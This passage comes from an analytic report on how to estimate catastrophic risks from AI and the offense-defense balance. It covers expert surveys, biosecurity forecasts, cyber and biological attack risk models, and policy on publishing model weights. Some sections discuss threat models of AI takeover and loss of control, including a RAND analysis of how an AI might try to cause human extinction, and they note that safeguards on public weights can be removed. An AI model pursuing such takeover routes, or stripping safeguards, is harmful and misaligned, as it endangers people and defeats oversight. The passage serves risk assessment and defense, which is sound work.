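Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. Worlds with frequent, deadly eruptions rarely last long, so the fact that life has survived already suggests that eruptions are rare. He shows that the two effects cancel out. Suppose survivors look back over eleven periods and find one eruption:

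| True chance of an eruption per period | Chance of exactly one eruption, and of surviving it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 11 | 3.9% |

The evidence favors the lower rate by about 72 to 1. If eruptions were harmless, both chances would be ten times as large, but their ratio would still be 72 to 1. The danger to the observers therefore should not affect their conclusion about the rate.

Thomas compares this to a study of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing about their diet from their age. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random, and all of them reached 100, that would be strong evidence that their diet was healthy. To show that humanity's survival is also evidence, Thomas imagines someone on Mars who would have survived the Earth's destruction. The Martian can treat the Earth's survival like a run of coin tosses, and a person on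 Earth who knows the same facts should reach the same estimate. Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree, because they think the number of observers in a world should affect how likely people consider that world to be.

The problem of missing observers is also smaller for many catastrophes than it seems. Bostrom's threshold of 15% leaves most people alive, and a commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* notes that many nuclear wars would leave survivors. *Anthropics made easy?* argues that surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, likewise thinks that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower people's estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war. The effect is limited, as these figures for a constant annual risk show:

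| Annual risk | Chance of 62 safe years | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 10% |
| 1% | 54% | 63% |
| 3% | 15% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Sixty-two safe years are strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year, but they barely help distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, even though that difference becomes very large over a century. Dynomight gives the example of someone who juggles chainsaws while climbing without a rope and feels safe after a few months without an accident. That is too little time to outweigh the obvious reasons to expect an accident.

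Near misses provide more information, but people interpret them differently. In a conversation quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, Julia Galef told the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have given many Cold War near misses about a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. At those odds, the chance of getting through ten such incidents without nuclear war would be less than 6%, which she took as a reason to doubt her estimates. Bostrom cites one study that put the chance of avoiding a war between the superpowers below 50%, as well as scholars who think the danger was always very low. Decades of research have not settled how dangerous the Cold War was.

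For a new technology, the record is even shorter. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n harmless trials, the chance that the next is harmful is 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that all possible rates of harm are equally likely at the start. If only three past technologies were powerful enough to compare with advanced AI, the chance that the next one would be devastating is 20%. If a thousand past inventions count, it is about 0.1%. Tabarrok's argument needs something like the longer list, but the record cannot show which list is right, because that depends on how closely older inventions resemble AI.

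For natural dangers, researchers can sometimes look beyond Earth's history. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses data on when planets formed to estimate that cosmic events sterilize a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Nobody has similar data on other civilizations that built advanced AI.

### Assessing what is not on the list

An assessor can still give unlisted pathways an explicit probability. In the earlier example, five independent pathways had a total risk of 9.6%. If the assessor thinks a fifth of all the risk comes from pathways missing from the list, the total becomes 12%. Halving every listed risk would then leave a total of about 7.3%, roughly a third of it from unlisted pathways. The share is a guess, but leaving it out means using zero, which is almost certainly too low.

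Comparing lists can make a guess at the number of unidentified pathways less arbitrary. Suppose two teams each name ten pathways and five appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and all pathways were equally easy to think of, there would be about 20 in total. The teams have found 15, so about five would be missing. Real teams read the same books and overlook the same unfamiliar dangers, so the true number missing is probably larger.

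The assessor can also give extra credit to defenses that do not depend on the kind of attack, such as air filters and food reserves. Background checks at laboratories help too, but only against attacks that need those laboratories. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of users a future weapon would need to devastate civilization could be anywhere from one to thousands.

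Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would protect against most kinds of black ball. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone that AI monitors for signs of an attack. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. He doesn't claim that this would be desirable overall, and he warns that it could help oppressive governments stay in power. Samuel Martin lists surveillance that outgrows its original purpose as a possible route to permanent totalitarianism. An assessor should therefore ask how much harm a defense against unknown attacks could do in the wrong hands, since mass surveillance could lead to catastrophe while air filters and food reserves would do little harm.

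Early signs can show when the list needs updating. Bostrom thinks the adaptation period could last several years if a new weapon at first requires rare skills and special equipment. An assessor can watch how quickly the cost and skill required fall, and whether accidents or test results exceed what experts thought possible, as happened at Castle Bravo. These observations are more reliable than predictions about who will benefit because, according to an article in War on the Rocks, attempts to forecast changes in the balance have often failed.

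Bostrom describes a scenario in which a laboratory publishes a discovery and a blogger explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Defenders might have only hours or days to respond, so only defenses already in place would help. He also warns that studying risks can increase them by giving attackers ideas, so an assessor may have to publish the probability of an unlisted attack without describing the examples behind it.

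## Expert surveys and risk models as common measures

A probability of catastrophe, or an expected number of deaths per year, can describe any pathway to catastrophe, including an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover. Feature ratings and test results have no such common unit. Researchers get these figures either by asking experts directly or by estimating the parts of an attack separately and multiplying the estimates. The figures measure risk, which depends on how many attackers there are and what they want as well as on the offense-defense balance. They can still provide evidence about the balance if they show how much a specific defensive measure would reduce the risk.

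### A survey of 24 risks

From September to November 2025, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in 37 countries how much harm they expected from 24 AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three monthly rounds, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

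The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving that outcome a 20% chance.

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-wide damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published online, covers ten kinds of harm. If a risk could cause several kinds, the experts had to judge it by the most severe.

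The experts gave answers for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new protections against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

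| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 45% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | About 40% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | About 30% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | 17% | 9% | About 45% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | About 60% |

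The first figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Inequality and unemployment, at 11%, was the fifth risk to stay above 10%.

The order of the risks is less certain than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the averages for every other risk in the table under business as usual. The ranking also depends on the measure. The experts rated false information among the five worst risks by average severity, at 3.44 out of 5 compared with 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, but gave it only a 12.8% chance of catastrophe.

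### What the gap between the scenarios measures

The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is hard to read as a measure of what defense can do, because nobody told the experts which mitigations to imagine. One expert may have pictured strict rules for AI developers while another pictured air filters in every school. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short because they thought a figure such as a share of national income would anchor people's answers without meaning much to them.

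"Business as usual" is ambiguous too. If a hospital buys AI software to repair its network, one expert could see existing practice and another a new protection. If some experts assumed that defenders would adopt such tools anyway, their business-as-usual answers already include part of the benefit of defense.

Risks that started higher also had further to fall. If mitigations halved every risk, one that began at 20% would fall by ten percentage points and one at 10% by five. Saeri and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the pattern. The experts may also have believed that mitigations work especially well against the most dangerous risks, or that work on those risks is already under way. The survey results don't show how much each of these explanations contributed. The risks from dangerous capabilities and from competition fell by about the same number of percentage points, but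 the risk from competition fell by much more in relative terms.

Even a precise gap would not determine a cost ratio, because the survey left out what mitigations cost, which ones would work and how attackers would respond. Suppose two risks both fall from 20% to 12%, one after governments spend $1 billion and the other after they spend $1 trillion. The experts would give identical answers, although defense costs a thousand times less in the first case. The 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore an estimate of residual risk (the risk that remains once defenses are in place) after an unspecified amount of defensive effort.

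### One million deaths or $100 billion

The survey's definition of catastrophe makes different harms look comparable when they may not be. If its thresholds of one million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, each death counts for $100,000. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or more than $8 million per death. At that rate, the survey's financial threshold is about 80 times lower than its threshold for deaths.

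This could make some risks look worse than others only because they cause financial losses. The question covered harm over five years, not only from a single event. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cite an estimate that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If cybercrime costs $200 billion a year and AI is responsible for a tenth of that, its share would reach $100 billion in five years without any disaster that most people would call a catastrophe.

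Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses end at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The researchers also acknowledge that a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

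Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The second category also combines cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons, which are three of the main pathways, so its 21% figure cannot show which of them the experts feared most, or whether defenders have an advantage in one and attackers in another.

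Overlap also makes the probabilities harder to combine. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against adding the figures because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If the 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If every catastrophe came from the same few events, that chance could be close to the largest single figure, 21.5%.

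### How much the experts know

Some of the 24 risks, such as cybercrime, have a track record, while others have none. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, particularly for risks without historical precedents. Expertise may not have helped much with those estimates. Anyone who rated weapons and cyberattacks had to judge both biological weapons and computer networks, so biologists and computer security specialists were working partly outside their fields.

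The panel may also have been more worried than other experts, since people concerned about AI risk may be more likely to volunteer for a survey on it, and each panelist rated the fields they had chosen to work in. In earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) did. Tournament estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, so it is unclear how much of the difference from the panel's estimates comes from the definition.

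An average can hide this disagreement. The 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* addresses a related question, the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' average was 16.2%, but their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from zero to 70%. The AI models' answers varied much less and averaged 10.2%. This agreement does not show that their estimates are more accurate, since the models may have been trained on the same texts.

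The survey also did not estimate the risk without AI. In a comment on Slattery's forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks, and experts might just associate it with everything it is becoming part of. For example, if the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack were 15% without AI and 16% with it, an expert could still report 16% as a risk "from AI", because any attacker would be using AI by then.

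### Forecasts with and without safeguards

A 2025 survey of biological risk avoided some of these problems by including a baseline and naming the safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability.

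| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguards | 0.4% |

For the last estimate, the experts assumed that the best AI models would stay under their developers' control, with protection against users who try to bypass the models' restrictions. They also assumed that companies selling synthetic genetic material would have to screen their customers and orders. By the median estimates, these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%.

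This is better evidence about defense than the gap in the larger survey, because other people can debate the same safeguards. But both safeguards make it harder to obtain a pathogen, and the comparison leaves out costs, as well as vaccines, clean air and other measures that would help after an attack had begun. It also assumes that developers keep control of the best models. That control may not help for long if freely available models stay only a few months behind, as AISI found them to be on cyber tasks.

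Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, the annual risk should then have been closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. They might instead have decided that the test meant less than they had thought, but then the 1.5% estimate would also need revising.

Before the trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, forecasters predicted its results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together.

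They also predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would only double. That is plausible if most people who could make a pathogen don't want to, or if an attacker would still face obstacles outside the laboratory. Judging whether a factor of two is right requires estimating how common that intent is and how difficult those obstacles are.

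### From attempts to damage

A risk model makes the steps explicit. In its simplest form, it multiplies four quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

AI may enable people who lacked the skill to attack, let each attacker try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, and increase the damage by opening up more valuable targets. Defense mostly lowers the chance of success, by repairing flaws, and limits the damage, through measures such as backups and vaccines. Deterrence and arrests can also reduce the number of attackers and attempts.

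Because the quantities are multiplied, small changes in each can produce a large change in risk. If AI raises all four quantities by 50%, expected harm becomes 1.5⁴, or about five times as large. If defenders also use AI to halve both the chance of success and the damage, expected harm is only about 27% higher than at the start. A model that includes only attackers' use of AI would show the fivefold increase.

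The same expected harm can come from very different threats. In this example, the first two quantities are combined into the total number of attempts:

| | Frequent attacks | Rare attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average time between successes | 1 year | 10,000 years |

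A few years of data are enough to check the estimate for frequent attacks. If it is right, about one attack should succeed each year, and the chance of seeing none succeed in five years is 0.7%. The thousands of failed attempts would also show whether 0.1% is a reasonable success rate.

Experience is almost useless for estimating the risk of the rare attacks. If the estimate is right, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is 99.9%. If the true risk is ten times as high, the chance is still 99%. Defenders could therefore see no successful attacks for a decade even if expected deaths were 10,000 a year instead of the estimated 1,000.

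Although the totals are equal, defenders can also learn more from frequent attacks than from rare ones. A hospital network that suffers many attacks can try a new defense and see whether fewer attacks succeed. A government that stores vaccines against a once-in-10,000-years attack will probably never find out whether they would work against a real attacker. It has to test the parts of its defense separately, for example by timing how fast factories can produce a vaccine.

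Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose the estimates of attempts, success and damage could each be three times too high or too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the comparable range is a factor of about seven either way. Independence is doubtful when one expert supplies all three estimates, since someone who overestimates attackers' skill may also overestimate their ambitions.

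### A model of AI-enabled cyberattack

Murray and colleagues, a team from the research organization SaferAI and several other institutions, built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks in 2025. Their scenarios include ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper from the same year, sets out the method in six steps:

- Researchers choose a set of scenarios that represent the wider range of possible attacks.
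- They describe each scenario in terms of attackers, attempts, the steps of the attack and the damage.
- They estimate the baseline risk, with little or no use of AI, from past cases and reports on attackers.
- They choose measurable signs of AI's ability, such as scores on a standard test.
- Experts estimate how much each quantity would change for an AI system with a given score.
- A computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which gives a range for the total risk.

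The methodology paper treats the final range as a measure of the experts' uncertainty. A wide range may therefore mean that the experts do not know how common or effective a single type of attack is, and it does not show that attacks vary a lot.

Breaking an attack into steps helps show how modest improvements from AI at each step could compound. In the earlier example of a network with five layers of defense, an attacker with an even chance at each layer succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raised that chance to 60% at every layer, the attacker would succeed about 8% of the time, or about two and a half times as often. If one layer were impossible to breach, though, help with the other four would make no difference.

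In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of the time than when they had little or no AI. The estimated risk was much higher still for an AI system that could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks used, Cybench and BountyBench. No single quantity explained the increase across the scenarios, and neither novices nor highly skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

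The link between test scores and real attacks is one of the weakest parts of the method. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, an earlier study from 2025, eleven experts estimated how AI would change an attacker's chance of developing and deploying malware. The study started from a 25% chance without AI and suggested an uplift of 5–10% from the models then available. Several experts expected a larger effect if AI could solve the two hardest tasks. But a test cannot distinguish between models that solve all its tasks, so a later, more dangerous model could receive the same risk estimate as an earlier one.

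Finding enough experts is also difficult. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one scenario, and Murray and colleagues used AI models as simulated experts for the other eight. The simulated estimates were similar to the human ones for the chance of success, but they showed less uncertainty and smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. If the simulated estimates understated the uncertainty, those eight scenarios would look better understood than they are.

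These models represent defense mainly through an attack's chance of success and the damage it does. A security team could use them to see which step of an attack would be worth blocking. But they mainly compare attackers with AI to attackers without it, which measures only how much AI helps the attacker. Estimating a change in the offense-defense balance would also require calculating the results when defenders use AI and recording what both sides spent.

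### A model of biological attack

Righetti's model covers one narrow threat, an epidemic caused deliberately by a single person or a very small group. It has six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities would still catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
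- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

Righetti estimates that such an attack has a 0.15% chance per year of causing an epidemic without further help from AI. If AI systems gave 10% more science graduates the ability to make a virus of moderate complexity and also helped with planning, he estimates that the chance would rise to 1.0% and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, he estimates 50,000 expected deaths a year.

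The ranges around these figures are very wide. His 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower central estimates, an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%, and were also very uncertain.

These results look consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's increase from 0.3% to 1.5%, but they are not independent confirmation. The institute helped Righetti run his survey, and the two projects also covered different events, since his included only attacks by lone individuals or tiny groups and the institute's included any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

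The laboratory trial with novices partly tests whether AI has reached Righetti's threshold. It found no increase in the share of people who completed the core tasks, but the upper end of its uncertainty range was an increase of roughly ten percentage points, from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial therefore did not settle whether AI had already reached a similar threshold in 2025. Its participants also had less training than the graduates in Righetti's model.

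No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. On that assumption, an annual epidemic risk of 0.15% means roughly one attack every 130 years, and a risk of 1.0% means one every 20 years. Even if AI had made attacks more than six times as common, a decade without one would be unsurprising.

In this comparison, AI helps only the attackers, so the share caught or stopped, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths are the same in both scenarios. Righetti labels his figures as estimates before mitigation, and notes that safeguards could reduce the risk significantly. In his model, bringing the risk back from 1.0% to 0.15% through public health measures alone would require defenders to cut the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to about 3%. Estimating the cost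 of enough clean air and respirators to do that would be a step towards a cost ratio.

Researchers can use the same form of model and still disagree. Righetti gives the example of Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. But a model lets readers find where the researchers differ. If two people disagree only about how many terrorists would attempt an attack, another laboratory trial is unlikely to resolve their dispute.

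### Deaths and dollars

Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars per year, while Righetti mainly measures it in deaths. Comparing cyberattacks with biological attacks therefore requires putting a dollar value on a death, and the choice of value can reverse the ranking. If cyberattacks were expected to cost $10 billion a year, they would rank above Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths from biological attacks only if each death were valued at less than about $714,000.

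| Value placed on a death | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, as the Delphi thresholds imply | $10 billion | $1.4 billion | Cyberattacks |
| About $8.3 million, as Righetti's conversion implies | $10 billion | About $117 billion | Biological attacks |

The value implied by the Delphi thresholds was probably not intended as a price for a life, and $8.3 million is a more defensible figure for deciding what to spend on safety. But even an agreed price would not measure how much worse it is for 14 million people to die in one epidemic than for 14,000 to die every year for a thousand years. A ranking by expected harm treats the two as the same if the epidemic happens once in a thousand years, because the expected deaths are equal, but a society might recover from the yearly losses and not from the epidemic.

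### Pathways without probabilities

Some risks do not fit a chain of attempts and successes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six risks as steps from a hazard through an event to a consequence, without giving probabilities. The six are biological and similar weapons, cyberattack, sudden loss of control to AI, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict. Chin avoids the term "threat modeling" because it implies an attacker, and several of these risks have none.

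For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI model that could help make a weapon, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Defenders can act early, by limiting what the model can do, or late, by making an outbreak less likely or less severe. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many kinds of work. Most people want that ability, so Chin argues that measures would have to come later, for example by helping people whose jobs disappear. For a sudden takeover, he puts nearly all measures before the AI system exists, since people might have little chance to respond afterwards.

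This comparison can reveal a plan that depends on defenses in the wrong place. For example, a government that relies on recovery may be well prepared for a cyberattack but unprepared for a takeover. The comparison cannot show whether an early measure would work better than a late one. Chin also illustrates each risk with only one scenario, so a measure that blocks that route might leave an easier one open.

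In a 2025 study, RAND researchers started from the most extreme consequence, human extinction, and examined whether AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate interference with the climate. One of them described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and argued that killing everyone would not be easy. The team concluded, for example, that a single nuclear winter would be unlikely to cause extinction.

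In the RAND team's analysis, humanity's large numbers and wide distribution are an unplanned defense. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of eight billion people, about 800,000 would survive. An AI system trying to kill everyone would have to find those survivors, and the team thought robots would need much more development before they could spread pathogens. The extra steps would also give people more time to notice and respond.

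The argument is reassuring only about extinction, since a disaster that left 800,000 survivors would still far exceed every other threshold for catastrophe. The conclusion also depends on whether human researchers can work out what a more capable system would do. Critics of RAND's approach can fairly reply that failing to find a workable plan is weak evidence that none exists. Its defenders can ask the critics to describe one, which is reasonable if the critics claim that extinction would be easy but less so if they claim only that it is possible.

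### What each method leaves out

The methods have different weaknesses, so a result from one can sometimes fill a gap in another. For example, a laboratory trial can supply a success rate for a risk model, and a pathway model can show which safeguards to name in a survey. The table also includes the cost ratios, formal contest models, checklists and tests discussed earlier.

| Method | Output | Treatment of defense | Main blind spot |
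|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | Attacker's cost divided by defender's | Counts what the defender has spent | Costs are unknown for most catastrophes |
| Contest success function | Expected success for given investments | Includes the defender's investment directly | The formula may not fit a real attack |
| Feature checklist | A judgment about which side has the advantage | Covers features such as repair and recovery | The weights can decide the result |
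| Test of an AI system | A success rate or score on a task | Often has no active defender | The response of a real organization or society |
| Expert survey | Probability of catastrophe by a certain date | Combines unspecified mitigations | Which defenses work and what they cost |
| Forecast with named safeguards | Probability with and without each safeguard | Compares specific measures | Costs, and measures outside the comparison |
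| Attempts-success-damage model | Expected deaths or dollars per year | Changes the chance of success and the damage | Rare attacks and threats without an attacker |
| Pathway model | A map of the steps from hazard to harm | Shows where measures could intervene | How likely each step is and how well measures work |
| Extinction scenario analysis | A judgment about whether everyone could die | Considers survivors and their time to respond | Lesser catastrophes and routes nobody has imagined |

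## What can be decided while the balance is unknown

Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to publish a model, who may use it first, and which defenses to fund before anyone has a complete way to compare attack and defense. They can often make these decisions without knowing whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, as long as they treat three questions separately.

### Level, direction and residual

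- The level is which side has the advantage now, and by how much.
- The direction is which way a particular step, such as publishing a model, would move the balance.
- The residual is how much risk would remain after the step.

Suppose an attacker can overcome a defense for a quarter of what the defense cost, a ratio of 1:4. A new measure changes the ratio to 1:2 and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Offense still has the advantage, although the balance has shifted toward defense. The remaining risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century.

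Someone who knew the current level of the offense-defense balance exactly could still be wrong about which way releasing a new tool would shift it. In the earlier example of a system with ten flaws, the attacker has a 61% chance of success whether each side finds a tenth of the flaws or nine tenths. Slightly better search tools for both sides would raise that chance in the first case and lower it in the second.

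Lohn thinks the direction in which the offense-defense balance in cyber conflict moves matters more than which side is ahead. Scholars have argued for decades about who has the advantage, and he doesn't try to settle the dispute or predict who will be ahead as AI improves. Whichever side is ahead, he reasons, people should look for technology and policy that move the balance further toward defense, and to do that they need to know how AI will shift it.

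This is good advice for choosing between two ways to protect a network, but it doesn't show whether the network is safe enough for a hospital to depend on. Moving the ratio from 1:1,000 to 1:500 doubles the attacker's costs but still leaves the attack cheap. Lohn recognizes that the remaining risk matters too, and that defenders who find it too high can disconnect a system or decide not to offer a service, such as voting over the internet. But he notes that defenders have had trouble estimating that risk accurately.

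### Three decisions

| Decision | Level | Direction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Not enough to decide | Needed for every pathway the model affects | Needed, because nobody can recall the weights |
| Giving defenders early access | Not needed | Needed, but often clear | Helps decide when to end the head start |
| Funding a vaccine platform | Not needed | Needed, but often clear | Helps decide how much to spend |

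A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of them can remove the model's safeguards or train it further on dangerous material, such as virology papers, and that the developer can no longer monitor its use. Later improvements can also make a published model more capable than it was when the developer tested it, so an estimate of the residual has to allow for abilities the model does not yet have.

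Because publication is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even when publication looks beneficial on average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that publishing a model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it would cause 5,000. Publishing now would prevent a net 400 deaths a year on average, or 4,000 over ten years. If a year of testing could show which case is true, the developer could wait and publish only if the model was beneficial. That would prevent an average of 8,100 deaths over the remaining nine years. Waiting would help less if the tests were unreliable or someone else published a similar model in the meantime.

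A company that gives defenders early access can correct its mistakes more easily because it still controls the model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "know-your-customer" checks, in which the company verifies who users are and why they need a dangerous ability, and cuts off anyone who misuses it. A head start usually helps defenders whether they are ahead or behind, but it could backfire if an attacker passed the checks or stole the model. Lohn warns that controlled access could give some customers weaker defensive tools than others, so a small water company might gain nothing from a program designed for large banks.

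The share of dangerous flaws still unfixed helps the company decide how long the defenders' head start should last. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws each month, an eighth are left after three months. A fourth month would fix only another sixteenth of the original flaws, while everyone outside the program kept waiting. The company should count a flaw as fixed only when users have installed the patch.

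A vaccine platform is a method of making vaccines that manufacturers can adapt to a new pathogen by changing one component. Righetti estimated deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers or tiny groups at 2,000 a year without further help from AI and 14,000 a year with it. A platform that prevented a fifth of these deaths would save 400 lives a year in the first case and 2,800 in the second. At the earlier value of about $8.3 million per life, that would be worth about $3.3 billion or $23 billion a year.

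A platform that cost $1 billion a year would be worthwhile on either estimate, while one that cost $10 billion would be worthwhile only on the higher estimate, unless its use against natural outbreaks made up the difference. The choice depends on how much harm the platform would prevent, which a government could not work out just from knowing that attackers have the advantage in biology.

### A rule that depends on the level

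Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule for technology with both civilian and military uses that requires knowing whether the technology favors attackers or defenders. They want such technology to spread widely if it favors defenders, and to be restricted if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The rule doesn't cover technology that favors attackers but could not cause a catastrophe, such as a tool for picking locks.

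Some people who oppose all restrictions on AI could accept the same rule. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, these people want developers to keep publishing weights because they believe AI favors defense. Hendrycks and colleagues think it often favors offense, for the reasons given earlier. The two camps therefore disagree about the level of the balance, the hardest of the three questions to answer.

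A general-purpose model is difficult to classify even if everyone agrees about each pathway. Suppose one model can find flaws in a web browser that updates itself every few weeks, find similar flaws in power-station software that nobody can patch, and help troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Browser developers could use it to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so the rule favors spreading it. The other two abilities could help attackers cause a catastrophe, so the rule also favors restricting it.

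Hendrycks and colleagues judge a model by its most dangerous ability. They suggest an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches expert virologists. Like the rule of taking the worst pathway, this prevents a large benefit to browser security from hiding a greater risk of a pandemic. The drawback is that browser developers cannot download the model and adapt it to their own needs.

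If a company keeps a model's weights private, people may still be able to use the model through the company's own service, and the company can set different rules for each ability. It could let everyone use the model to search for browser flaws, limit help with virology to researchers it has checked, and filter other dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some AI systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts to get around such safeguards. Once the weights are public, users can remove the restrictions, so the company has to judge the model by the worst thing it can do.

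The rule also classifies a technology, while a company has to decide on a particular step, such as whether to release a model. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one changes little. Lohn notes that even widely available attack programs could help defenders test their own products. Whether attackers would gain more from them depends on how much defenders improved their systems in response.

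The rule is most useful when the evidence about the level is strong, as it may be for a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen while few buildings have clean air. When the evidence is weak, the rule is not enough to decide whether to publish the weights. The company can still compare the likely effects of publication with those of controlled access, giving extra importance to the fact that it can publish later but cannot undo publication.

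### The case for building defenses first

People can also try to improve the balance by developing defensive technology faster than offensive technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this "defensive acceleration". The Course Correct describes his agenda as the standard version of an increasingly influential idea. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that attackers have an edge in biology but that future technology might shift the balance toward defense. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program has a similar aim.

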